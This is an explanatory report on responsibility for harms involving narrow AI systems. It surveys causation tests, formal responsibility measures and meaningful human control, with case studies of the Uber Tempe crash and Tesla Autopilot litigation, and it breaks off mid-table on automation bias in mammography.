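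Matthias's own medical example fits this description better than it fits his argument. The lung-cancer program was deliberately set to avoid missing cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. He excuses the programmer for a false alarm because the programmer had done the best anyone could and the program's limits were clearly known. Those are reasons to think nobody did wrong, whether or not people had lost control of the machine.

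His dismissal of statistics is therefore the weakest part of the case against narrow systems. A known error rate is no guarantee, but people are often responsible for risks without knowing whom they will harm. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 stroke patients a year with a program that it knows will miss 3% of them, or about 30 patients. If it also arranges for nobody to read the unflagged scans, it cannot excuse any of these misses as unforeseeable. It must explain why it accepted that rate, and it is to blame if a reasonable second check would have caught most of the misses.

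Meeting a target on average is not always a good enough explanation. Lang and colleagues describe the argument that a program which diagnoses correctly 97.5% of the time may satisfy an accepted standard, much as a factory may ship batches with 2.5% defective goods. But a program could miss every stroke in a region of the brain that accounts for 2% of strokes, miss only one in 200 of the rest, and still find about 97.5% overall. A developer that reports only the overall figure leaves out the failure in that region, which a doctor most needs to know about.

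The argument is stronger for narrow systems that do keep learning, such as the lift controller. Even there, somebody chose to let the system learn, and a fixed task makes it easier to limit what it can do. Long waits are the obvious way for a lift controller to fail, so the lift company could add a rule that sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes, without having to predict the executive's delay.

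It also matters whether an organisation deploys the system. Critics of Sparrow can point to a military commander, but Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that other AI cases have no one in a comparable role, such as self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably predict. A hospital or employer that deploys a tool does fill such a role. A family car has only its maker and its driver, and the driver may effectively be a passenger.

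The best candidate for a responsibility gap involving a narrow system comes from Lang and colleagues. In their case, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a program with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the program before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the program, he would have trusted his own judgment.

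The doctor was free to recommend the biopsy and knew that the program could be wrong, so any gap in responsibility here does not come from a loss of control. If he is blameless, it is because he followed the best evidence he had, as doctors without AI sometimes do with equally bad results. He may not be blameless, though, since an untreated cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The program does remove part of the explanation, because he can tell the family why he trusted it, but perhaps nobody can tell them why it classified this tumour as benign. Lang and colleagues conclude that there is a gap, and want clinicians, hospitals and developers to take on some responsibility voluntarily, which a later section considers.

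For narrow systems, the argument seldom shows that no human is morally responsible. More often it shows that a careful person may be blameless, which was true before AI. Legal responsibility is separate, since a legislature can give patients a right to compensation without deciding whether anyone is morally responsible.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into mathematics. They model a group of humans and AI agents and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, subject to four conditions:

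- An agent has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- An agent's share is no greater than the probability of the outcome, given what the agent did and knew.
- At least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

They prove that no division can satisfy all four if the group contains a feedback loop of humans and sufficiently autonomous AI agents. They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The group's score is the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops.

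If the score is *a*, the model implies that no member of the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. The second condition limits each member's share of responsibility to that probability. The first condition excludes everyone outside the loop, so in a loop of *n* members the shares total at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With three members, the threshold is about 0.667. At a score of 0.7, their shares total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

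The proof needs three further assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a mixture of a part aligned with human wishes and an autonomous part. An agent must have some ability to foresee an outcome exactly when it has some effect on that outcome. The feedback must settle into a single stable state.

Most narrow systems don't meet the theorem's conditions, whether or not these assumptions hold. The stroke program passes its result to a radiologist and does not adjust to the radiologist's response, so there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's clinical example has a loop that joins a diagnostic program, a treatment recommender and a doctor, but it scores 0.175 on the figures they chose, far below the threshold of 0.667.

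Lane-keeping is a better candidate, because the car and driver respond to each other's steering. A loop of two has a threshold of 0.5. But if the driver would approve of 95% of what the system does, the first number is 0.05, so the score cannot exceed 0.05. A narrow system that passed the threshold would have to act against its user's wishes more than half the time, and few people would keep using it.

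The second condition causes problems even without AI. Suppose a radiologist clears a scan knowing that one patient in 100 with similar scans has a stroke. Under this condition, the radiologist's share of responsibility for a missed stroke can be at most 0.01. If the hospital and the developer know the same figure, the three shares total at most 0.03, even though the case involves no loop and nothing autonomous. Likewise, a drunk driver with a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone on the way home could bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility for the death.

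Tibebu and Shemtaga nonetheless maintain that a valid division always exists in systems without loops. To prove that one exists below the threshold, they assume that the relevant probabilities add up to at least 1. They justify this assumption by citing a legal test of causation, but that test is for determining who contributed to a harm, not how likely the harm was. They also ran simulations on 3,000 artificial groups, but only to check that the model is internally consistent.

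A valid division in the model can assign some of the responsibility to AI agents rather than all of it to humans. In the clinical loop, two of the three members are programs. If all three could foresee the outcome equally well, the division that Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend would give the doctor one third of the responsibility and the programs two thirds.

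## Causation: whether a person's act or omission contributed to the harm

In a negligence claim against the radiologist who cleared the stroke patient's scan, a court asks whether the radiologist's carelessness made a difference to the injury. Suppose the radiologist glanced at the scan for two seconds, but the signs were so faint that ten careful minutes would not have revealed them. Then the carelessness did not cause the injury, even though clearing the scan contributed to it.

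### The but-for test

Courts usually decide causation with the but-for test. Under this test, the defendant's wrongful conduct is a cause of the claimant's injury only if the injury would not have happened without it (Robertson, 2009). The claimant normally has to show that the conduct was more likely than not a cause.

*Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (Fischer, 1992) explains why the test is harder to apply to omissions. A court tests an act by imagining that the defendant had not done it, but for an omission it has to imagine the missing act and guess what would have followed, including how other people would have reacted. In a 1920 American case, a captain drowned after falling off a barge that carried no life buoys. The owner was not held liable because nothing showed that a buoy would have saved the captain, who sank before anyone could have thrown one.

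Many complaints about AI tools concern omissions. In the case of the developer that did not disclose its program's weakness with strokes at the back of the brain, the patient must show that the hospital would have read a warning and told its radiologists to look harder at such scans, that the radiologist would then have seen the stroke, and that treatment would have saved the arm. If each of these four steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%, which is not enough. Fischer notes that courts often accept weaker evidence when the missing precaution was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred, and that some presume the precaution would have worked unless the defendant shows otherwise.

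### When two safeguards both lapse

Suppose the stroke program sends its alerts to an on-call doctor's phone. One night, a bug that the developer should have caught stops an alert from going out, and the doctor has carelessly left the phone switched off. The developer can argue that an alert would have reached nobody, and the doctor can argue that no alert would have come even with the phone on. Both are right, so under the but-for test neither caused the injury, even though the patient would have received treatment if both had done their jobs.

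Fischer discusses the same puzzle using the example of a rental car company that failed to repair a car's brakes and a driver who never applied them. In 1928, the Alabama Supreme Court held in such a case that the company was not liable to the injured pedestrian, because its carelessness had not caused the accident. But most modern courts hold a person liable for carelessly lighting one of two fires that merge and burn down a house, even if either fire alone would have destroyed it. Fischer finds the rulings on paired omissions inconsistent, partly because many judges do not notice the problem.

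Courts that do notice it will often ask a jury whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Montana's highest court did this in 1990, in a case where a bank had failed to disclose information to a business that a poor economy might have ruined anyway. But nobody has said what makes a factor substantial. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes the legal scholar Dan Dobbs, who called the test "not so much a test as an incantation". Weigand fears that juries will use it to hold people liable for conduct that was neither necessary for the harm nor enough to produce it.

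The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") is a more exact alternative, and is essentially the definition of a cause that Porter and colleagues use. The bug, together with the stroke and the other circumstances, was enough to leave the patient untreated whether the phone was on or off. Those circumstances would not have been enough without the bug, so the bug was a cause. By the same reasoning, the switched-off phone was also a cause.

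There is also a practical reason to depart from the but-for test here. *But-for Causation with Multiple Injurers* (Lando, 2018) shows that the test can leave two parties with too little incentive to take care, because one party's negligence may reduce the difference that the other's makes. If the developer expects doctors to leave their phones off, and the doctors expect the bug to remain, neither side would reduce its liability by correcting its own failure, so both can stay careless indefinitely.

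### When a machine's output breaks the chain

A narrow AI program's output often comes between a person's act and the harm. The act can still have contributed to the harm even if nobody chose that particular output. If a developer set the threshold too high and the program therefore failed to flag a scan, the developer's choice affected the patient through the missing flag.

A person does not contribute to the harm if the program's output would have been the same whatever they had done. If a clerk types in the wrong age for the stroke patient, but the program ignores age and misses the stroke because of a bug, the clerk's mistake contributed nothing to the harm. Similarly, a reviewer's carelessness contributes nothing if the program acts before the reviewer can see the case.

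In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider systems that decide cases when their confidence is high and pass the rest to a human. If such a system wrongly decides a case that a human would have got right, instead of passing it on, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on, but not to the human reviewer. Since the program cannot be held accountable, that leaves the designer, who may be the hospital if it chose the confidence threshold.

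Schölkopf and Jin give the same verdict when the human would have made the same mistake. They accept that passing the case on would then have changed nothing, but they argue that a trustworthy system should ask for help when help might be useful. That is a standard of good design, and a designer who fails to meet it in such a case has not caused the harm in the but-for sense.

Even when the but-for test is satisfied, a defendant is not liable for an injury that is too remote from the conduct. Open Casebook explains that this is the rule of proximate cause, and that courts often apply it by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Suppose a driver turns on lane-keeping on a road with faded markings, against the manual's advice. If the car loses the markings and hits a cyclist, the driver's conduct is a proximate cause of the crash, because this is the danger described in the manual. If instead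 a faulty update jerks the wheel, as it would have done on any road, turning on lane-keeping is still a but-for cause, but a court might well find the crash too remote from the driver's carelessness about the markings.

### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

The but-for test has only two possible answers. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) instead proposes scoring responsibility from 0 to 1. A person who did not cause the outcome scores 0, and a person who did scores 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person alone. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters scores 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

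Suppose a bank's program wrongly refuses a loan, and two human reviewers both approve the refusal. If either reviewer could have stopped the refusal alone, *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the bank reverses a refusal only when both reviewers object, one reviewer's objection would have mattered only if the other had objected too, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2. The but-for test would count neither as a cause in this second case. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly as percentages of the damages.

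The scores also depend on which facts the model includes. For the on-call doctor, a model with only the bug, the phone and the missed treatment gives the developer and the doctor 1/2 each. A fuller model also includes whether the phone blocked an alert from the program. It blocked none, because the program sent none. On Chockler and Halpern's definition, the bug is then the only cause and the doctor scores 0. They make the same point with two people who throw rocks at a bottle. The first rock shatters it, so the second thrower is not a cause, although the second rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The formula cannot settle whether the phone resembles the second rock, so lawyers for the developer and the doctor would argue about that.

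Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility score a person should have expected, given what they believed before acting. Suppose a loan reviewer is sure that the other reviewer will approve, and thinks it equally likely that the bank requires one objection or two. The reviewer's degree of blame is the average of the scores in those two cases, 1 and 1/2, which is 0.75. If the staff manual stated that one objection was enough, a lawyer could argue for using what the reviewer should have known, which would raise the figure to 1. Neither score accounts for intentions or for what else the person could have done, and Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgment needs both. The responsibility score still matches ordinary intuition fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which it predicted people's judgments better than a simple counterfactual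 model did.

### Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share

A reviewer who handles thousands of files with the same tool raises a different question, which is how much the human adds on average. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, answer it with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a decision with two possible results, one of which has probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

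H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible outcomes. If the outcome is certain, the entropy is 0.

Douer and Meyer define the human's share of causal responsibility as H(Z|X)/H(Z), where X is the tool's output and Z is the final decision. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the output, and H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The share is 0 if the output is enough to predict every decision, and 1 if it doesn't help predict them at all.

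Suppose a tool flags 20% of files, and a reviewer departs from it 10% of the time, at random.

- The reviewer ends up flagging 90% of the files that the tool flagged and 10% of the others. That is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26% of all files.
- The entropy of a 26–74 split is 0.827 bits, so H(Z) = 0.827.
- Once the tool's output is known, the only uncertainty is whether this file is one of the 10% on which the reviewer departs from it. The entropy of a 10–90 split is 0.469 bits, so H(Z|X) = 0.469.
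- The reviewer's share is 0.469/0.827, or about 0.57.

A reviewer who always follows the tool scores 0.

The measure reflects how much a person changes the decisions, whether or not the changes improve them. The reviewer in the example gets more than half the responsibility for departures that had nothing to do with what was in the files. More random departures would raise the reviewer's score further, to about 0.80 if the reviewer departs 20% of the time and to 1 if the reviewer ignores the tool and tosses a coin. A careful colleague who overrides the tool on just 2% of the flagged files and 2% of the others, and is right each time, scores only about 0.19.

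A low score is also ambiguous. Douer and Meyer treat it mainly as a reason for leniency, and warn that blaming people who contributed little exposes them to unjustified liability. In their model, if the tool is more than twice as good as the human at telling the two kinds of case apart, and both weigh errors in the same way, a rational human's share falls below 20%. It would be unfair to blame someone for relying on a much better tool. But a reviewer who approves every file without opening it also scores 0, and if the bank hired that reviewer to check the files, the score is evidence of a neglected duty. To distinguish justified reliance from neglect, an investigator needs to know whether the reviewer opened the files and whether they contained anything that would have exposed the errors.

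The measure describes an average over many decisions, so nobody can calculate it for a single accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events: the human's share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the decision was. In the paper's example, a warning system raises an alert which, taken alone, implies a 72% chance of a real problem. What the human sees implies a chance of only 1%, and the two together imply 8%. The human dismisses the alert, and the problem turns out to be real. The human supplied 79% of the information, but the decision gets the top score for reasonableness.

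They also set the human's share at zero when a car brakes without the driver's involvement. This compares the driver with the braking system at one moment. The driver may still have helped cause a collision by speeding beforehand, and the calculation omits the engineers who decided when the brakes should engage.

### Laboratory tests of the measure

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their predictions on 60 students in a simulated factory inspection. The students judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a tool's verdict. For half of the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped heavily, which made the task hard. Every student used both a less accurate tool and an accurate one. The table compares the share that the model predicted for an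 ideally rational person with the average share calculated from the students' choices.

| Student's task | Tool | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The gap was largest for students who had the hard task and the accurate tool. They overestimated their own ability and overrode the tool too often, so their higher "responsibility" consisted largely of added mistakes. As a group, they did worse than if they had always followed the light.

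In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two tools that were equally good at telling the items apart. One had a threshold so cautious that it flagged 65% of the good items. The model predicts that a rational person would rely on this tool less, so the human share would be 73% instead of 12%. Across the two experiments, predicted and measured shares were strongly correlated. But the participants were students judging rectangles for small rewards, so the results may not apply to radiologists or loan officers.

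### Decisions taken in sequence

Organisations often have people review an AI's output one after another. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) define responsibility more strictly than Chockler and Halpern do, counting a person as responsible for an outcome only if that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. Both reviewers are responsible for the wrongful loan refusal if one objection is enough to stop it. If the bank requires two objections, neither reviewer is responsible under this definition, although Chockler and Halpern would assign each a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

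Jiang and Naumov's own example is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and the governor agree. If the board turns down an innocent prisoner, it can point out that the governor might have refused anyway. The governor, in turn, had no power to overrule the board. The same problem arises if the governor decides first. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) finds a similar gap in a missile launch that requires a president and two officers. All three are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have stopped it. If the launch does not happen, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch.

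In other cases the order matters. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that faces disqualification unless a woman and a man on the team wear the same colour. If Ann, Bob and Charles all choose at once and their colours clash, none of them is responsible. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a clash. A bank could likewise ensure that somebody is always responsible in this sense by letting the last reviewer reverse a refusal without anyone else's agreement. It could check by hand whether a rule for two or three reviewers ever leaves nobody responsible. For complicated rules, Jiang and Naumov prove that no efficient general method of checking this exists, assuming that P does not equal NP.

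These gaps come partly from the definition of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that under another common definition, a board and a governor who both refuse are each responsible, because either refusal was enough to guarantee the execution.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the formal work to decisions with uncertain results. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they collide. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. For each car, Mu and Najib calculate how much not braking raised the chance of a crash if the other car braked and if it did not, then average the two increases. The first car's increases are 0.48 and 0.8, so its score is 0.64. The second car's are 0.08 and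 0.4, so its score is 0.24. The scores total 0.88 rather than 1 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars had braked.

The first car scores higher because braking would have done more good. But if the second car could hardly stop because its owner had let the tyres wear smooth, the owner's neglect would lower the car's score. The owner would not appear in the calculation unless someone included the decision to keep driving on those tyres as a separate act.

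## Control: whether a person could have prevented the harm

A person can contribute to a harm they could not have prevented. For example, a radiologist whose software automatically closes unflagged scans cannot catch a stroke the software misses. Control is one of the two usual conditions for moral blame. Courts in negligence cases consider much the same question when they decide what a reasonable person would have done and whether that would have prevented the harm, although negligence law does not list control as a separate element.

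### What control takes in practice

Someone who supervises a narrow AI system needs authority, information, time and skill to prevent its errors. Authority is the power to stop the system or reject its output. A radiologist who has to justify every disagreement with the program to a manager has less authority than the hospital's policy suggests. Information includes the case and the system's weak points. If a radiologist can open the scan but has never heard that the program misses strokes at the back of the brain, she does not know to look hardest there.

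The time a person has to review each decision is easy to calculate and often short. A recruiter who must approve a hiring filter's decisions on 600 applications in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, if they take no breaks. The reviewer also needs the skill to do the task, or at least to recognise when the machine has done it badly. That skill includes staying alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, which is harder than it seems.

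A person who lacks even one of these may not have control. The recruiter may have years of experience and full authority to reject the filter's decisions, but 48 seconds is not enough to read a long application properly.

Other people may have had control earlier. The recruiter's employer chose the daily quota, and the filter's developer chose what to show on the screen. A person who can do nothing at the moment of an accident may still be to blame for how they prepared, as in Königs's example of the engineer with the untested vehicle.

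### Driver assistance and automated driving

Cars have produced the best-documented disputes about control, which depend largely on what the driver is supposed to do. Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the system continuously helps with steering, acceleration and braking, but the driver is fully responsible for driving, according to a footnote in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report on a Texas crash. Tesla's Autopilot and its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems.

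From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. A Level 3 driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At higher levels, no driver needs to stand by. This report later covers cars with no supervising human, along with the rules that name a responsible party in advance.

The levels describe who is meant to perform which task, not whether a person can perform it or who is legally liable. A Level 2 driver is "fully responsible" in the engineers' sense even if the car's design makes it very easy to stop paying attention.

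### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a more demanding idea of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it without agreeing on what it meant. The paper gives it two conditions, tracking and tracing, which are moral and have no direct legal force.

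A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Suppose a car slows when a child steps into the road. If it would have kept its speed on an empty road, it tracks the child's presence. If it slows at that spot every day because of an error in its map, it doesn't track the child's presence, even though the child is just as safe.

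Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later separated proximal reasons, which are close to the act, such as wanting to pass a lorry now, from distal ones, such as plans and values. As Baum and colleagues recount, a car can respond perfectly to each instruction to slow down or merge and still fail to track the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it. In a car, that person could be the driver, or an engineer who knows that the lane-keeping software fails on faded markings and can limit where it runs. If the driver has been misled about the software and the engineers never learned how it behaves on real roads, nobody meets the condition.

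Neither condition requires a person to be able to step in at the last moment. An automatic brake that stops a car faster than any driver could may be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right reasons and its engineers understand it. Putting a person in the driver's seat does not provide meaningful control if the car fails to respond to those reasons and the person does not know that it will fail.

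As Baum and colleagues acknowledge, the account leaves open the large question of whose reasons should count. A driver may want to go at 62 mph, while a person standing by the road has an excellent reason to want the car to slow down. Designers cannot build a car that tracks both people's reasons, so they have to rank them, and the theory does not say how.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with experimental software that did all the driving on mapped routes. Rafaela Vasquez, an employee, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

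The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and labels it a vehicle | Has just looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Still looking down |
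| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators occasionally encountered some.

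Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software was designed not to brake hard if that could only soften a collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's path, the standard braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

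The car largely failed the tracking condition, because a person crossing the road was the most important reason for it to slow down and barely affected its behaviour until 0.2 seconds before impact. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy, because Uber's engineers knew about the delay and the disabled brakes, having chosen both.

The case against the operator is also strong. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Phone records indicated that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

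She therefore met most of the conditions for control. She could take over at any time by braking or steering, nothing blocked her view, and she had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The investigators were less confident that she could keep watching. They describe prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely because it seldom fails. They conclude from earlier research that "humans are very poor at this task".

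Uber had made the operator's task harder. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second employee from each car, leaving one person to watch the road and record problems. Its cameras would have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

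The agency determines probable cause to prevent accidents. It does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and later charged only the operator, Vasquez, accusing her of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. One of them argued that, with nobody else in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

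These arguments are compatible. If the lawyer's point is true, it is a reason to blame Uber as well. The plea establishes nothing about Uber because no court tried the company.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Uber employed the operator in Tempe and could train, watch and dismiss them. A private motorist has no employer doing this, so the manufacturer is the only other party with much influence over how the motorist supervises the car. *Benavides v. Tesla* is the leading American case on how much of the responsibility the manufacturer should bear.

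On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, with Autopilot on. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he dropped his phone while calling an airline to book a flight, and bent down to find it. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

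McGee had control in the ordinary sense. He could have left the phone alone, braked, or switched Autopilot off. He had also ignored repeated warnings that he was not supervising the car properly. Autopilot sounded a warning when it detected too little force on the steering wheel, and a driver who kept ignoring the warnings got a "strikeout" and was locked out of Autopilot. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. But a driver could end the lockout immediately by putting the car in park and then back into drive.

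The claimants settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum and sued Tesla. In June 2025 the federal court in Miami allowed two main design-defect theories to go to trial. The first was that Tesla let drivers turn Autopilot on where it was not built to work. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways with no stop signs or crossing traffic, but the car did not stop them from using it elsewhere. The second was that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Pressure on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, and some owners got around the check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. One of the claimants' experts testified that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

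Under each theory, Tesla could have done something before McGee dropped his phone. A limit on where Autopilot worked would have prevented him from using it on that road. A lockout lasting until the next day would have left him driving without Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Tesla's best answer is that its technology did not cause the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's ability to slow down by itself, and an inattentive driver in an ordinary car would have gone through the same stop sign. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. This is persuasive if McGee would have reached for the phone anyway, but less so if he bent down because he trusted the car to drive itself for a few seconds, which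 jurors could reasonably believe he did.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable, holding it 33% responsible (Insurance Journal) and McGee 67% (Marquette Law School, 2025). This was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

News reports give two totals for the damages, $329 million and about $243 million. The first is the jury's whole award, as Law360 reported at the time. It consists of $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The second is Tesla's share. Tesla must pay all of the punitive damages but only 33% of the compensation, or about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

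The percentages therefore understate how much Tesla has to pay. Jurors thought McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, but more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages for its own conduct. The claimants' evidence about that conduct included Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot. Such statements also bear on control, because a driver who hears that a car is safer than a human has some reason to relax.

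Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee alone caused the injuries, that the car was not defective and that the company had given extensive warnings (Tesla, 2025). It also argued that jurors should not have heard Musk's statements or evidence about other accidents. The company said carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised nothing new.

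Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In a brief filed on 9 July 2026, the business groups argue that the jury penalised Tesla for leaving out three technologies that were not standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot could run, cameras that watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The last could make cars brake for things that are not there and cause rear-end collisions.

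On the same day, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

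### The accelerator in Katy, Texas

A driver's statement that "the car was driving" can be wrong, and the car's data may show this. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight on at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver, Michael Butler, told police the self-driving software was on.

He was partly right. Investigators found that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the Level 2 system, and not Autopilot, as some early reports said. But he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The NTSB published these findings in July as preliminary and has not determined a probable cause. Prosecutors had charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

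Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* that Avila's family has sued both Tesla and Butler. The suit relies on the kind of argument that succeeded in Florida, but the accelerator data make this case harder to win. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, so an override does not by itself clear the manufacturer. But the claimants in his case could explain how Autopilot's design had let him stop watching the road. Nothing published about the Katy crash yet explains how the software's design could have led a driver to floor the pedal. Unless such an explanation emerges, the conclusion is that Butler controlled the car's speed and Tesla had little part in how he used that control.

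### Experiments with people who supervise AI

One crash cannot show whether a driver was unusually careless or reacted as most people would. Experimenters can give many people the same faulty system and count how many catch the error.

Researchers in medicine usually look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who each assigned standard categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but the experimenters had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

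| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
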